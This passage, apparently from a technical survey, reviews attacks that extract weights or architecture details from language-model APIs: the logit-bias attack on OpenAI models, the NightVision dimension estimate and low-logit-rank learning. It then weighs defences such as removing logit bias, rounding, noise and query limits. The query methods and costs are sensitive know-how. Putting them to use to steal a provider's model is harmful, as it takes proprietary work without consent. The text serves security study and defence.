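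### What low rank has revealed in commercial models

Researchers have extracted weights from commercial language models by exploiting the low rank of a different matrix. A language model multiplies its final internal vector of d numbers by the output projection, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This produces one logit per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A logit vector may have 100,000 entries, but all of a model's logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

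Carlini and colleagues collected logit vectors for more than d random prompts, where d is the model's hidden dimension, and counted the singular values that were clearly larger than rounding error. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048, they counted 2,047. The same singular value decomposition recovers the output projection up to an unknown invertible d by d matrix.

OpenAI's interface returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. The attack uses this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, along with a fixed reference token. All five log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels when the learner subtracts the reference token's log-probability from the other four, so each query gives four logits relative to the reference.

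With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. Finding d cost $1 for ada (d = 1024) and $2 for babbage (d = 2048), and recovering their output projections cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding d cost $200 and $800. They did not extract those models' projections, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were correct. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

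In this attack, the learner reconstructs whole output vectors instead of using rank-one sensing of weights. Random prompts are enough, and the answers contain no information about any score matrix. The attack also reaches only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 4096, the output projection has 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the previous layer.

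They also showed how to narrow the unknown d by d matrix to an orthogonal one, which has about half as many free parameters, although they had no efficient algorithm for this step. The final normalisation layer places the internal vectors on a sphere, so the logit vectors lie on an ellipsoid, whose shape provides the extra information needed. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) builds on this result to study one layer deeper. If a layer passes information through a narrow nonlinear bottleneck, the internal vectors can span many dimensions while lying on a curved surface of much lower dimension, and the dimension of that surface reveals the bottleneck.

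### Attacks on today's narrower interfaces

In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* still described OpenAI's interface as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. A year later, Ellis, Wang and colleagues reported in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that most commercial providers no longer allow logit bias and return only the log-probability of each generated token.

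The NightVision attack estimates d under these restrictions. It sends the same prompt up to a million times, and each answer reveals the log-probability of one randomly drawn token. To build a matrix with no missing entries, it needs more than d tokens that appear for every prompt it keeps. It therefore uses prompts made from character sets such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. Prompts of these kinds were probably absent from the training data, and they make the model spread probability across many possible next tokens. The singular values of the resulting matrix again indicate d.

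Ellis and colleagues estimated d for 32 open models that they ran themselves, with an average error of 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. A typical attack needed about 4 × 10^11 tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. For the models where the estimate came within 30%, the attack would cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack. NightVision also uses response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters, with average errors of around 50% for models above 3 billion parameters.

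The table compares what the learner may send and see in four of these settings.

| Work | Input | Answer to one query | Target | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | any real vectors | one exact number | one attention head | W and v |
| Zheng and colleagues | real vectors of limited length | d rounded numbers | one transformer block | all identifiable weights, approximately |
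| Carlini and colleagues | text, with logit bias | five log-probabilities | complete commercial models | d, and the output projection up to a linear map |
| Ellis and colleagues | text | one token and its log-probability | complete open models | estimates of d, depth and size |

The learner recovers far less in the last two rows, where the interface is realistic, than in the first two.

### Low rank across whole sequences

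The output projection limits the rank of the logits for the next token only. To study longer stretches of text, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a matrix with one row for each opening text and one column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The output projection alone does not force this matrix to have low rank.

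In several open models with up to 7 billion parameters, the matrix was nevertheless close to low rank. The i-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b. When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 1/2 the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. OLMo-1b had α = 0.374 before training, so the structure emerges during training.

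Golowich and colleagues used the structure to continue a prompt while querying the model only on other prompts. They wrote the target prompt's row as a linear combination of the rows for scrambled, meaningless prompts, then used the same combination of those prompts' logits to choose each next token. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were. Finding the coefficients required logits for the target prompt, but the researchers expect another model could supply them.

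They also proved that if the matrix has rank exactly k, a learner can approximate the model's distribution over texts with a number of queries polynomial in k, the vocabulary size, the text length and the inverse of the error. Each query must return the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. With random samples of text alone, the problem is believed to be intractable even for k = 2. A model with rank exactly k is equivalent to a simple recurrent network whose state is k numbers, and each new token multiplies that state by a matrix specific to the token.

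Real models have only approximately low rank, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the theorem to that case. A simplified version of the paper's algorithm, applied to a small story-writing model, produced a rank-4000 copy that writes readable stories. The extended theorem doesn't cover OLMo2-1b, the language model measured in the paper. It requires the approximation error to fall like 1/k^C as the rank k grows, for a large constant C, but the measured error fell like 1/k^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank.

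This line of work is closer to the setting of real models than the sensing theorems are, because its inputs are ordinary tokens and it treats the model as a whole. However, the learner gets a different network that behaves similarly, not the original weights. Current interfaces also don't provide the answers this approach requires. If each answer contains one log-probability, a learner needs at least 100,000 answers to replace a single query to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

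### Defences and their costs

If a model accepts only text, attackers can't choose input vectors freely, which all the sensing methods require them to do, and ordinary users lose nothing. The evidence that this restriction protects the weights is indirect. Carlini and colleagues list token inputs as the first reason why earlier extraction methods don't scale to production models. But the example with three tokens shows that recovery can still be possible with a finite vocabulary.

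An API that returns fewer numbers denies attackers the real-valued answers their linear equations need. But hiding log-probabilities is not enough if users can still set logit bias. Carlini and colleagues found logits by adjusting the bias until a different token became the most likely. Their best version took 3.7 queries to recover 18 bits of each logit, compared with a quarter of a query for 23 bits when the API returned five log-probabilities per answer. Removing logit bias stops both attacks, but developers use logit bias to keep outputs within a required format or to imitate fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of these uses. Without logit bias, NightVision can still estimate d, though much less efficiently.

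A provider that returns only text still reveals the model's probabilities to anyone who samples often enough, but precise estimates are expensive. Estimating a probability of 10% to within a hundredth of its value takes about 90,000 samples, and each further digit of precision takes a hundred times as many.

Rounding a model's answers breaks the assumption that they are exact, and few users would notice the loss of a few digits. How much it hinders recovery depends on the method. At d = 4096, the published guarantee for a single head requires errors of around 10^(−11) or less, and Kim and Kim's method for several heads mostly failed even with double-precision answers. Zheng and colleagues recovered useful copies of whole blocks from 16-bit outputs, but they could choose their input vectors and received a vector for each query. Rounding is probably more effective when the provider also accepts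 only text, because the learner then can't enlarge its input vectors to compensate.

Added noise has a similar effect, but it harms users more. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can reduce it to a tenth by sending the same query 100 times and averaging the answers. A provider can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same input. Bhattamishra and colleagues allow for such fixed errors only if they are very small. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise would stop their attack but could make the model less useful.

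A more targeted form of noise hides only the dimension. Adding extra columns, multiplied by small random numbers, to the output projection of GPT-2 Small made the model appear to have d = 1024 instead of 768. This barely changes the predictions, but the test covered only one model. Another proposed defense is to put a nonlinear layer, wider than the vocabulary, before the final matrix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights.

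With query limits, the learner may not be able to make as many queries as it needs. At 10,000 queries a day, the million queries for a single head would take more than three months. But the learner can prepare the probes in advance, divide them among a hundred accounts, and finish in about a day. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. To stop people from using several accounts, the provider would have to pool records of all users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

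Detecting unusual inputs would restrict the learner's choice of probes. NightVision's strange prompts, each repeated up to a million times, look easy to spot, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated such detectors in other machine learning systems, and that a robust one would have to improve on the state of the art. A strict detector would also block some legitimate users, such as researchers who test models on odd inputs. A learner might avoid detection by using more ordinary text, since linear measurements only have to be varied enough to determine the unknowns.

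### An early warning or an artificial setting?

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed five obstacles to full extraction: token inputs, activation functions other than ReLU, components such as attention and normalisation, the size of production models, and imprecise outputs. At the end of that year, the known exact methods covered little beyond small ReLU networks. By the end of 2026, researchers had overcome three of the obstacles in synthetic blocks: other activation functions, components such as attention and normalisation, and imprecise outputs. That pace is a reason to read the theorems as an early warning, and a provider would be unwise to rely on the complexity of attention to protect its weights.

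The two remaining obstacles support the opposite reading. The largest block recovered so far has about a million weights, several thousand times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model, and every successful attack on attention weights described here used vector inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues call their setting somewhat simplified and see no immediate implications. A thief could also more easily train a new model on the original's answers, and Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extracting weights adds much to that threat.

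For services that accept only text, the second reading fits the evidence better. The warning applies more directly to systems that let outsiders choose or compute the vectors entering a private layer. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that extracted the private final layer of one such system. That layer followed a public pretrained encoder, which anyone could run to calculate the layer's inputs. If the private part were an attention head with a precise numerical output, the user would know the inputs to every measurement and would be limited mainly by which vectors the encoder can produce.
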